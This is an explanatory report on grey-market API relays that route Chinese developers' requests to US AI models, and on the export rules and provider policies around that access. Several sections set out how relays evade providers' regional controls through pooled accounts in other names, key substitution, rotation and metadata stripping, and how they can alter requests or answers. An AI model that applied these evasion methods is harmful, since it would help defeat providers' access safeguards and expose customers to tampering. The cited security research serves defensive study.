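# API routers and US limits on Chinese developers' access to frontier AI models

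## What is an API router, and how does it differ from a relay?

An API router is an online service that takes a program's request for an AI model, forwards it to the company that runs the model, and passes back the answer. Developers in many countries use routers because they save work. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading US developers of AI models, refuse to serve users in China, but a grey market of unauthorised routers forwards those users' requests anyway. Chinese programmers call such a router a transfer station (中转站). English names for it include API proxy, shadow API and relay.

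### One request to a model

The company that develops a model and serves it to customers is the model's provider. Most people use a provider's models through a chat window. For software, providers also offer an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which a program sends a request over the internet and gets the answer back as data. The sample request in OpenAI's *Developer quickstart* names a model, GPT-6 Astra, and supplies one line of text: "Write a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn." The program can then print the story it gets back, store it or pass it to other software. A coding agent, which is a program that lets a model read and edit software on its own, sends a series of these requests, each containing the files and earlier steps that the model needs.

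Every request also carries an API key, a secret string that the customer creates in an account with the provider. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, usage counts towards the customer organisation behind the request, and a revoked key stops working within seconds. The key does not show who wrote the request. Anyone who holds it can send requests on the account holder's bill, which is why OpenAI tells customers to keep it secret. The trade in relayed access depends on keys identifying accounts rather than the people using them.

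Providers bill by the token, a short piece of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token averages about three quarters of an English word, or four characters. The unicorn request has eight words and 51 characters, so it is about 10 to 13 tokens. A thirty-word story would add about 40. Prices for GPT-6 Astra start at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI. At those rates, the question costs about a hundredth of a cent and the answer a fifth of a cent. The real bill can be higher, because many models produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and OpenAI charges for these as output. A discount matters little for a request this small, but a programmer whose coding agent uses ten million output tokens in a month owes $500 for the output alone.

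### What a router adds

A developer who wants to use models from four providers has to manage four accounts, keys and bills, and write code for each provider's format. A router replaces all this with one account. OpenRouter, one such service, offers more than 600 models from more than 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). The provider count includes companies that host models with downloadable weights but did not develop them. Customers write each request in OpenAI's format and can switch models by changing little more than the model's name.

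OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the other reasons to use it. The customer pays from a single prepaid balance and sees all usage in one record. If a provider returns an error, OpenRouter automatically sends the request to the next provider, so an application built on it can keep running through an outage. Customers can also have requests sent to the fastest or cheapest host.

Routers charge little for this. OpenRouter passes on the providers' own prices and earns its money from a fee on purchases of credit. In December 2025, it said the fee was 5.5%, with a minimum of $0.80. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare runs a comparable service, and under its *Unified Billing* a customer pays $105 for $100 of credit. A developer who already has an account with a provider can instead give OpenRouter that account's key and use the router only for its single interface.

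Customers who use an intermediary have to trust it with their requests and the answers. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the path of a request. The customer's software sends the intermediary a model name, the text, any instructions and settings, and a list of tools the model may use. The intermediary chooses where to forward the request and returns the answer with a model name and a token count. Encryption protects the connections from customer to intermediary and from intermediary to provider, but the intermediary decrypts the request in between. It can therefore read and keep everything, change the instructions, send the request to a different model or edit the answer. The customer sees only what the intermediary returns, and the intermediary controls all of it, including the model name.

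A lawful router has these powers too, but it is restrained by its published commitments and by customers knowing which company to hold to them. OpenRouter promises to log the time, model and token count of a request but not its text, unless the customer agrees to more logging in return for a 1% discount. Customers' privacy also depends on the providers that receive requests from the router. Rašić reports that the cybersecurity firm Dragos planted unique keys and prompts in requests to OpenRouter and confirmed leaks at several of these providers. OpenRouter then removed them.

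### What makes a relay different

A relay is a router that runs without the provider's permission and serves barred users through accounts held in other names. Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes in the newsletter ChinaTalk a server outside China that receives a developer's request, forwards it as if it came from the server's own location, and returns the reply. Qian notes that the mechanics sound identical to OpenRouter's.

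Researchers define these services differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Wu and colleagues call any third-party service of this kind a relay, permitted or not, and ten of the twenty in their sample advertised the official price or more. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", which it defines as services that get around a provider's regional limits, sell access on their own credentials and do not disclose where they send requests. It excludes OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI because their routes are public. This category is close to what Chinese developers know as a relay, and much narrower than the one Wu and colleagues use.

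The first difference between a router and a relay is whether the service has the provider's consent. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* allow a customer to resell the service only with Anthropic's express approval. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) now similarly require anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform" to obtain OpenAI's review and approval first. Consent also comes with the provider's regional restrictions. OpenRouter's terms of May 2026, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas reproduces, forbid customers to disguise their location to reach what it calls Restricted Models. Because consent is contractual, a service can lose it suddenly without changing its software. A router that OpenAI turned down would be offering OpenAI's models without authorisation even if it had no customers in China, but it would be a relay only if it also served barred customers.

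Permission determines whose accounts carry the traffic. A router with permission can buy from the provider openly, in its own name, or use the customer's own key. A relay has to hide what it is, so it spreads its customers' requests over an account pool, a stock of provider accounts that, according to Qian, specialised merchants register or acquire in bulk. When the provider suspends one account, the relay moves the traffic to others.

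Price can also distinguish a relay from a router. A million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $50 from OpenAI and, with the 5.5% fee, about $52.75 through OpenRouter. Qian reports that relays sell access to Anthropic's models for as little as a tenth of the official price. The same discount on Astra would lower the price to $5, which no honest reseller that pays list price could match. But relays can also charge full price, so an ordinary price doesn't establish a service's standing with the provider.

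The last difference is whether the provider can find out who the customer is. With both kinds of service, the provider receives requests from the intermediary. DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's new rule, explains that many relay users share one key, so OpenAI sees a single caller and can act only against the whole key if one of them misuses the model. With a lawful router, the provider can at least turn to the router, which has its own customer accounts. OpenRouter gives providers a channel for reporting customers who abuse their services. With a relay, the provider usually can't trace the customer any further. Of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who were not transparent about their identity. Such an operator may know a good deal about a customer from the payment and the full text of every request, but has a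 strong incentive to keep it from the provider.

### Three groups of users

Discussions of "Chinese developers" and US models tend to run together people with quite different purposes.

Individual programmers, students and academics are the most visible group. Qian lists professors, tech workers and hobbyists among relay customers, many of whom want the US coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The evidence is stronger for researchers. In papers from two large 2024 AI conferences, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects whose published code called a language model through an API, and 21 of them used at least one shadow API. They then searched other public code for the same services and found 187 papers in all, most by authors at institutions in places such as China where providers restrict access. They decline to treat this as misconduct in itself, given the cost of official access and the pressure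 to publish.

The second group is companies that build products or run internal work on the models. Qian writes that some buy access through relays and build it into their own applications. Larger firms, at least for a time, could take the more respectable route of using a subsidiary incorporated outside the barred regions, which could hold an account in its own name and needed no relay. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic complained that businesses from China and other barred regions kept using its services through such subsidiaries.

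The third group, by far the smallest, consists of laboratories that train rival models. They want the answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A laboratory collects many questions and the stronger model's answers to them, then trains its own model to respond in the same way. Its model can gain much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the effort. OpenAI bans the use of its outputs to train substitutes for its models, and argues that distillation can transfer abilities without the safeguards.

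Anthropic and the White House have both accused Chinese laboratories of doing this through large networks of false accounts. Qian thinks they misread the market by treating the networks as something a few laboratories set up for the purpose, when relays sell openly to anyone who can pay. Qian's account rests on informal conversations and public posts and gives no figures for the size of each group, so it does not establish how much of the traffic the laboratories generate. It does show that the groups are hard to separate in practice, because one account pool can carry requests from all of them. A student's coding session could end up as training data if the relay keeps its logs and sells them. Chinese developers say this happens in some cases, but Qian could not verify that it is a systematic practice.

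The US government's interest in the third group comes largely from its export controls, which are rules on sending goods, software and technology abroad. These rules, run mainly by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), require a licence to send some items to certain destinations or recipients. The best-known AI example is the controls on Nvidia's advanced chips. But Culpium's *AI Flash Boys, Pulling Wool, and China's Fight to Catch the US* points out that the bans on Chinese use of US models come largely from the AI companies themselves.

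### Main events, 2024 to 2026

- July 2024: OpenAI cuts off access to its API from China. Culpium recalls that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had offered OpenAI's customers a "relocation plan" within hours of the announcement.
- September 2025: Anthropic extends its restrictions from location to ownership. It now refuses any company that firms based in China or another unsupported region own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly, wherever that company operates.
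- February 2026: Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of coordinated distillation of its models. By Qian's account, it reports a single proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts.
- 23 April 2026: The White House releases a memo that accuses Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, again as Qian relates it.
- 12 November 2026: An update to Anthropic's policy takes effect that clarifies which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).
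- 20 November 2026: OpenAI's approval requirement for intermediaries takes effect, as OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms. OpenAI had published it on 21 October and named model routers and AI gateways as examples, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported. An app that merely uses a model for its own features needs no approval on that account.

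## Who bars Chinese developers from US models: the government or the companies?

For the most part, the companies bar Chinese developers. As of early December 2026, no general US export rule stops an American provider from answering a request because it comes from China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limit Chinese access under their own rules. The one exception lasted 18 days in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models.

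Published accounts disagree about who bars Chinese developers from US models. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis, says that the US government bars users and companies in China from tools like Claude and ChatGPT. It therefore treats relays as a way around export controls. Six months earlier, Culpium had attributed the bans largely to the AI companies. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (July 2026) takes a position between these two, saying that current rules block direct access to a handful of frontier models, including GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

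Culpium's account matches current law. Chainalysis mistakes company policy for government policy, and The Next Web described restrictions that began and ended within about a month.

### How the export regulations work

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To apply them to a transaction, the exporter has to establish whether it involves an item that the regulations cover, whether anyone is exporting that item, and whether the export needs a licence.

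An item is a commodity, software or technology. A chip is a commodity and a compiled program is software. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as the drawings for a chipmaking machine. A language model is hard to classify. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, sit in a file that a thief or a buyer could copy and run elsewhere, so they resemble the software and technical data that BIS has always controlled, but a service that takes in questions and returns answers doesn't resemble either. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never treated a model itself, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology before June 2026.

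An export happens when someone sends or takes an item out of the United States in any manner. Moving it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it on within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. A company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, such as an engineer in its own California office.

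Licensing questions arise only when someone exports an item, however sensitive the product or unwelcome the customer. Whether the exporter needs a licence then depends on the item's entry in the BIS classification list, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

### Why answering a query has not counted as an export

When a programmer in Shenzhen asks a model on a server in Virginia to find a bug in some code, the model runs in Virginia and a few hundred words of text come back. The weights stay on the server, so the programmer cannot copy them, inspect them or keep using them once the provider closes the account.

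BIS settled its view of such arrangements long before anyone sold access to language models. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The customer uses the machine without receiving it. Mayer Brown also cites a 2011 opinion and notes that companies rely widely on all three, which are still on BIS's website.

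According to Wiley, BIS considers software exported if a company sends the code abroad or lets people abroad download it. BIS does not count running software on a US server for foreign users as an export, so long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary API access to a model meets these conditions.

The last condition means that a model's answer could itself be an export if it contained controlled technology, such as restricted manufacturing details for a weapon part, even though the model never moved. This would depend on the content of the answer, so a coding session would not automatically be an export.

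The opinions are also easier to change than a statute, because they record only how BIS interprets its own regulations. Whether BIS could lawfully adopt a different interpretation is disputed. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access, and Mayer Brown takes the bill's existence as a sign that BIS lacks that power now. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) makes the related point that selling computing capacity located in the United States to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

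### The control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The government did once write a rule that covered models. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and a new classification entry, 4E091, for model weights. The entry covered closed weights, which a developer keeps to itself, and only for models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It excluded open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding explained at the time, but included weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology.

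Even if this rule had been in force, it would not have stopped OpenAI from answering a question from Shanghai. It restricted who could receive a copy of the weights, and an API customer never receives one. The rule came closest to banning a service in how it treated rented computing power. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes a presumption that certain cloud services would result in an unauthorised export of a controlled model, which in effect restricted the sale of those services to Chinese entities. The concern was that a customer would train a large model on rented American chips and then take the finished weights home.

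Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed entry 4E091.

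The "remote access" in the title of the November rule means access to chips. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China or another country under a US arms embargo. A volume is significant if it exceeds 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works on. The threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre that begins such a service after buying its chips also needs a licence.

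The rule narrows the old cloud opinions but, in Wiley's view, does not on its face entirely upend them. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule's subject as advanced chips and servers. The rule targets a Chinese laboratory that rents a thousand chips in Malaysia to train a model, but not a Chinese programmer who sends questions to someone else's model.

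### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Most of The Next Web's claim is based on a letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reproduces the wording, which required Anthropic from then on to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model to any country, or to share it with a foreigner anywhere. Officials had heard that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the reported flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

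Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, because Commerce uses it to inform one company that it needs a licence for something that doesn't require one under the published rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, and keeps them private. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner.

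Commerce relied on two powers. One lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the ordinary definitions of export, reexport and transfer among the provisions the letter applied to the models.

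According to Mayer Brown, Commerce did two new things here. It treated the model itself as a controlled item, without identifying a product that the model was necessary to develop, produce or use. It also treated API access as a release of that item, which contradicts the cloud opinions. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using country-specific rules to require a licence for Canadians and Germans.

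The letter therefore applied to all foreign users, not just those in China, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce then eased the licence requirement in two steps. On 26 June it exempted named organisations and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under control until 30 June, when Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The next day, Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic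 had restored global access to Fable. Anthropic still offered the model only in the places where it chooses to sell.

Two White House offices, those for cyber policy and for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Commerce's letter did not concern OpenAI, and Axios reported no licence requirement behind the request. On 7 July, after tests by a Commerce Department centre, the government approved a broad launch, and OpenAI set the public release for two days later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

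The three models on The Next Web's list had been restricted either by a legal order from the Commerce Department or by OpenAI's limited release, which was a favour to the White House. Neither restriction still applies, as Commerce had withdrawn its order by the start of July and OpenAI's limited release ended on 9 July.

The order is no longer in force, but the legal theory behind it remains. At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the department's actions, saying that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). Members of Congress had asked about the letter's basis in June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to have the letter struck down. If BIS now believes that its existing powers cover remote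 access, it could send a similar letter to any provider. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which BIS was reacting to what two particular models could do for hackers and made no claim over AI models in general.

### The Entity List, the 1260H list and the affiliates rule

Reports on Chinese access to US models often mention that a customer is "blacklisted". There are at least two blacklists, and neither prohibits a provider from answering a query.

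BIS maintains the Entity List. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed party items that are subject to the EAR, including many that could otherwise go to China without a licence. This requirement can block a chip sale or a download, but it generally does not block hosted access, because listing a customer does not change what counts as an export. Under the reading in the cloud opinions, a listed company that types a question into a hosted model has not received an item.

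The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a defence law, covers companies that the Pentagon believes have ties to China's military, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), the list directly restricts the Pentagon's own procurement, and companies doing business with the US government must also comply with it. It does not forbid American companies to sell AI services to listed companies. Being listed damages a company's reputation, which may be why Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious".

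The Entity List traditionally did not cover separately incorporated subsidiaries of the companies it named, so a listed firm could buy through a sister company. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *One Year Suspension of End User Controls for Affiliates of Listed*, the rule counts direct and indirect stakes and adds together the shares of several listed owners, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would be covered.

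The rule was in force for about six weeks. Tan recounts that China's Commerce Ministry responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which US manufacturers need for magnets, and that the two governments then agreed to a truce in which both backed down. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. As that year was ending, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The later notice gives no policy reason for the two extra months.

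Even if the rule returns in January, it will do little by itself to restrict API access. Exporters would need a licence to supply thousands more possible customers, but this would apply to API access only if a hosted model's answers counted as exports.

### What the companies forbid

A provider can refuse service to anyone its contracts and usage policies exclude, whether or not the service counts as an export. For example, a student in Hangzhou who uses Claude through a relay is breaking Anthropic's rules, but under BIS's long-standing interpretation, nobody has exported Claude to the student. A customer who breaches a provider's regional restriction usually loses their account, while a company that breaches an export licence requirement risks civil and criminal penalties.

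All three large US providers draw a line somewhere around China, but not the same line.

OpenAI restricts access mainly by location. It blocks direct access from mainland China, and the Atlantic Council says it also restricts access in Hong Kong. It accepts some Chinese-owned companies in other places where it believes it can police how they use its models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that nationality alone should not decide whether a customer gets access. It has not said what percentage of Chinese ownership would make a customer unacceptable, which leaves much to its own judgement.

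Google is the most permissive of the three. It told the *Financial Times* that it sells its AI services in both Hong Kong and Singapore and relies on a ban on distillation in its usage policies. It also admitted that geographic restrictions alone will not keep out a determined user. According to Culpium, people in mainland China still evade curbs to reach Google's models, among others. Google treats Hong Kong differently from its competitors and from the US government, whose export controls count Hong Kong as part of China.

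Anthropic has the strictest rule of the three and is the only one to make ownership a test in itself. In September 2025, it announced a ban on companies "whose ownership structures subject them to control" exercised from places where it does not sell. The announcement gave ownership of more than 50% only as an example, so the ban was based on control from the beginning.

The version in force since 12 November 2026 spells this out. As EconoTimes paraphrases it, the policy bars the use of Claude in unsupported regions and also applies to an entity in any of these cases:

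- it is incorporated in an unsupported region;
- it has its headquarters there;
- people or organisations there own a majority stake in it;
- people or organisations there control it.

Any one of these is enough to bar a customer. A company registered in Delaware but run from Shenzhen is barred because its headquarters are in China. A Dubai firm that is 40% Chinese-owned passes the majority test but is still barred if that stake brings control, for instance through the right to appoint most of the board. The 50% example in the 2025 version mentioned companies. The new version also mentions people, so it plainly covers a business owned by a private individual in Beijing. According to ConductAtlas, the policy applies to customers who use Claude through cloud providers and other companies' products as well as Anthropic's own.

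Anthropic justified its restrictions in 2025 by saying that a subsidiary abroad could use its models to build applications that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services", according to a statement quoted by RTÉ. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a commercial interest, because a Chinese competitor that trains on their models' answers takes business from them. OpenAI reports suspected distillation to the government, and Anthropic lobbies for broader export controls on AI software, but their terms of service are still company rules rather than federal law.

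China has its own restrictions. Beijing has not formally banned American models, Culpium notes, but it blocks them with its national internet filter, the Great Firewall, and regulates their use through censorship laws. A developer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude therefore has to get around both Anthropic's restrictions and the Chinese government's, though Beijing often tolerates people who get around its own.

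### A Singapore subsidiary under each rule

To see the differences clearly, suppose that a large technology company in Hangzhou is on both the Entity List and the 1260H list. It has a wholly owned subsidiary incorporated in Singapore, whose engineers work there and want API access to a US model hosted in the United States.

Under the EAR, the subsidiary needs no licence to receive the model's answers, because BIS usually reads the rules to mean that using a hosted model involves no export. The parent's presence on the Entity List does not change this. While the affiliates rule is suspended, the parent's listing does not extend to the subsidiary. If the rule returned, the listing would extend to it, and a US company would need a licence to send the subsidiary a restricted program to install, but the engineers could still query the hosted model. The 1260H list does not affect the purchase.

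The subsidiary needs a licence to buy advanced Nvidia chips for its Singapore office, because the licence requirement follows the parent's headquarters. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this had been the case since November 2023, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). If the subsidiary now rents more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power from a data centre, that data centre comes under the November rule. The US government thus restricts the subsidiary's access to chips because of where its parent is based, but does not do the same for answers from a model that runs on the same kind of chip.

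The providers treat the subsidiary differently. Google can accept it if it agrees not to distil its models. OpenAI can decide whether to accept it. Anthropic refuses it because its majority owner is in an unsupported region.

| Rule | What the rule restricts | Can the subsidiary use a US model through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| EAR, general rule | Exports of chips, software and technology | Yes, a hosted answer has not counted as an export |
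| Entity List | Exports to listed parties | Yes, for the same reason |
| Affiliates rule, suspended to 10 January 2027 | Exports to firms that listed parties own by at least 50% | Yes, even if BIS revives the rule |
| 1260H list | US government purchasing | Yes |
| June 2026 letter to Anthropic, withdrawn | All foreign access to Fable and Mythos | No, from 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| OpenAI's regional restriction | Use from China and Hong Kong | Possibly, at OpenAI's discretion |
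| Google's regional restriction | Use from unsupported places, and distillation | Yes, if it does not distil |
| Anthropic's regional restriction | Use from unsupported places, and firms that owners there control | No |

If the Hangzhou company instead held exactly half of the subsidiary and a Singaporean investor held the rest, the affiliates rule would cover the venture because its threshold is at least 50%, but Anthropic's majority test would not. Anthropic would then have to decide who controls the venture, which an outsider can rarely tell from a company register. If the parent were on neither list, the affiliates rule would not apply, but Anthropic's answer would stay the same because its restriction doesn't depend on whether a Chinese owner is listed.

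The subsidiary needs its Singapore address to satisfy OpenAI, since export law did not generally prevent OpenAI from serving the parent in Hangzhou directly. The Next Web and the Atlantic Council both explain this route as a gap in export controls, with a Chinese parent buying through Singapore because only mainland China is restricted. That explanation is accurate for goods whose licensing depends on the destination, but it misidentifies the source of the restriction on hosted models.

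### The sales that came to light in July 2026

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have used this route. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they supply AI services to the three companies' Singapore-registered subsidiaries. The Next Web, which relayed the story, stressed that the sales were legal. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not respond to the newspaper's questions. The reports give no contract values or token counts, so the size of the business is unknown.

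The news drew particular attention because OpenAI had just suspended API access in June for users affiliated with Alibaba, one of these corporate families, over suspected distillation and reported the activity to the US government. Neither The Next Web nor the Atlantic Council identifies the suspended users as the Singapore subsidiary, and OpenAI's suspicion is not proof of distillation. Anthropic also accused Alibaba that month, in a letter to a Senate committee about some 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That case involved false identities, whereas OpenAI and Google knew their Singapore customers by name.

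Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log in. The Atlantic Council supports this view with its study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, which found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries across borders to escape restrictions in any one country. The Israeli firm QuaDream, for instance, used a company outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls blocked direct sales. The Atlantic Council expects AI buyers to do the same, and wants the true owners disclosed at every step in the chain of resellers and business customers.

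The comparison is fair in terms of corporate structure, though the spyware firms were sellers moving away from their regulator, while Alibaba's subsidiary is a buyer whose parentage OpenAI knew. That knowledge is the stronger part of OpenAI's case for serving such customers. A subsidiary with a contract has a name, a bill and a usage record, and OpenAI could suspend the Alibaba users in June because it could tell they were connected to Alibaba. The case is weaker because OpenAI acted only after spotting the suspicious activity, and a suspension does not recover answers a customer has already collected.

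Anthropic's ownership rule avoids that risk with any customer the company correctly identifies. It also leaves a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore with no permitted way to buy Claude for any purpose. Such a firm can do without, choose OpenAI or Google, or use the same relays that serve programmers on the mainland.

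## How does a request from China reach a US model through an intermediary?

The programmer's software connects to a relay, which opens a separate connection to the provider from its own internet address, using an account in another name. The relay normally passes on the text of the request unchanged, but it withholds almost everything else that could identify the programmer to the provider.

### One request, from Shanghai and back

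Suppose a programmer in Shanghai wants a coding agent to use GPT-6 Astra to fix a failing test. The programmer has already paid the relay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, which Qian describes as the usual methods. In Chainalysis' survey of 100 such services, 40% also took cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value is pegged to a currency such as the dollar. In return for the payment, the relay gave the programmer a prepaid balance and a key that works only with the relay. OpenAI would reject this key.

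The agent collects the instruction, the error message and the relevant files, about 20,000 tokens in all, and sends them with the relay's key to a server outside China. Network operators along the way can't read the encrypted code, but they can see that an address in Shanghai is exchanging data with a server abroad.

The relay decrypts the request when it arrives. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), any router then checks the caller's key, selects an account from the pool, attaches that account's credential and forwards the request over a second encrypted connection. The request now comes from the relay's address instead of the caller's address in Shanghai, and it carries the pool account's key instead of the caller's. OpenAI's records will show the named account holder as the customer, perhaps someone in Canada who has never heard of the relay. The instruction,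 error message and files are unchanged unless the relay edits them.

OpenAI receives a normal request, sent with a valid key from a country it serves. Its servers check the account's credit and limits, run the model and send the answer to the relay, whose address is the only one they have. If the answer is 500 tokens long, the exchange costs 22.5 cents at list prices, which OpenAI charges to the pool account.

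The relay counts the tokens again and deducts its own price from the programmer's balance. At a tenth of the official rate, that would be 2.25 cents. It then sends the answer to Shanghai. The programmer isn't named on OpenAI's bill and can't see from the relay's bill which OpenAI account was used.

The agent applies the fix, runs the test and sends another request. Each request includes the earlier steps, so the model can continue the task even if the next request goes through a different account. But switching accounts costs more, because providers charge very little for text they have recently processed for the same account. Qian notes that relays lose this discount when they rotate accounts often. Routers can avoid the loss by keeping each session on one account, which Xie and colleagues call session affinity.

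Lawful gateways swap keys in the same way. Fastly's *How AI Runtime Control works* describes a service that identifies the customer's "virtual key", applies limits, substitutes the provider's credential and forwards the request. But Fastly's customers bring their own provider accounts, so the provider has a contract with the company using its model.

### What each party can see

Four parties handle the request or its traffic: the customer, the relay, the network host that rents the relay its server, and the provider.

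| | Customer | Relay | Network host | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | No, only the size and timing of the traffic | Yes, as the relay forwards it |
| Answer | Yes, as the relay returns it | Yes | No, only the size and timing of the traffic | Yes |
| IP address | Its own and the relay's | The customer's and the provider's | The customer's, the relay's and the provider's | The relay's |
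| Identity | Its own, but often not the relay operator's | Sometimes only a key and a payment record | The name of whoever rents the server | The name on the pool account |
| Payment | What it pays the relay | What customers pay it, and what it pays for accounts | Rent for the server | What the pool account pays |

The table describes the simplest case, in which the host doesn't break into the server it rents out. If the customer or the relay connects through another proxy, the receiving party sees that proxy's address instead.

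*80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that researchers at the network security company Team Cymru watched more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connect to one cluster of relays. The researchers could measure how much data went each way but couldn't read the prompts or answers, so they couldn't tell what the customers were doing.

The provider can read the customer's prompt, but the address, identity and payment details it sees belong to the relay or its account pool. If 300 programmers share ten accounts, the provider sees ten busy customers, so it can't count users by counting accounts. One programmer's afternoon of work may also be spread over four accounts, each carrying requests from dozens of other people, so the provider can't reconstruct one user's activity from a single account.

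The prompt can still expose the customer, for example through a company name in a file or a comment in Chinese. Software also attaches technical details, known as metadata, to requests, and some operators remove them. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists automated metadata "sanitization" among the tactics that US agencies attribute to Chinese AI companies.

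The customer can't see what happens beyond the relay either. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that the answer reaching the customer is the one the model produced. A provider could sign its answers to expose any changes, but the relay could still read them.

Xie and colleagues propose handling the text inside a sealed part of the processor, where the relay's operator could not read or alter it. The customer's software would check that part before sending anything. The operator could still choose accounts and count tokens. The design would help customers, by keeping their code private, much more than it would help a provider such as OpenAI, which would still receive an ordinary request from a pool account and learn nothing more about who the customer was.

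### What relay software does

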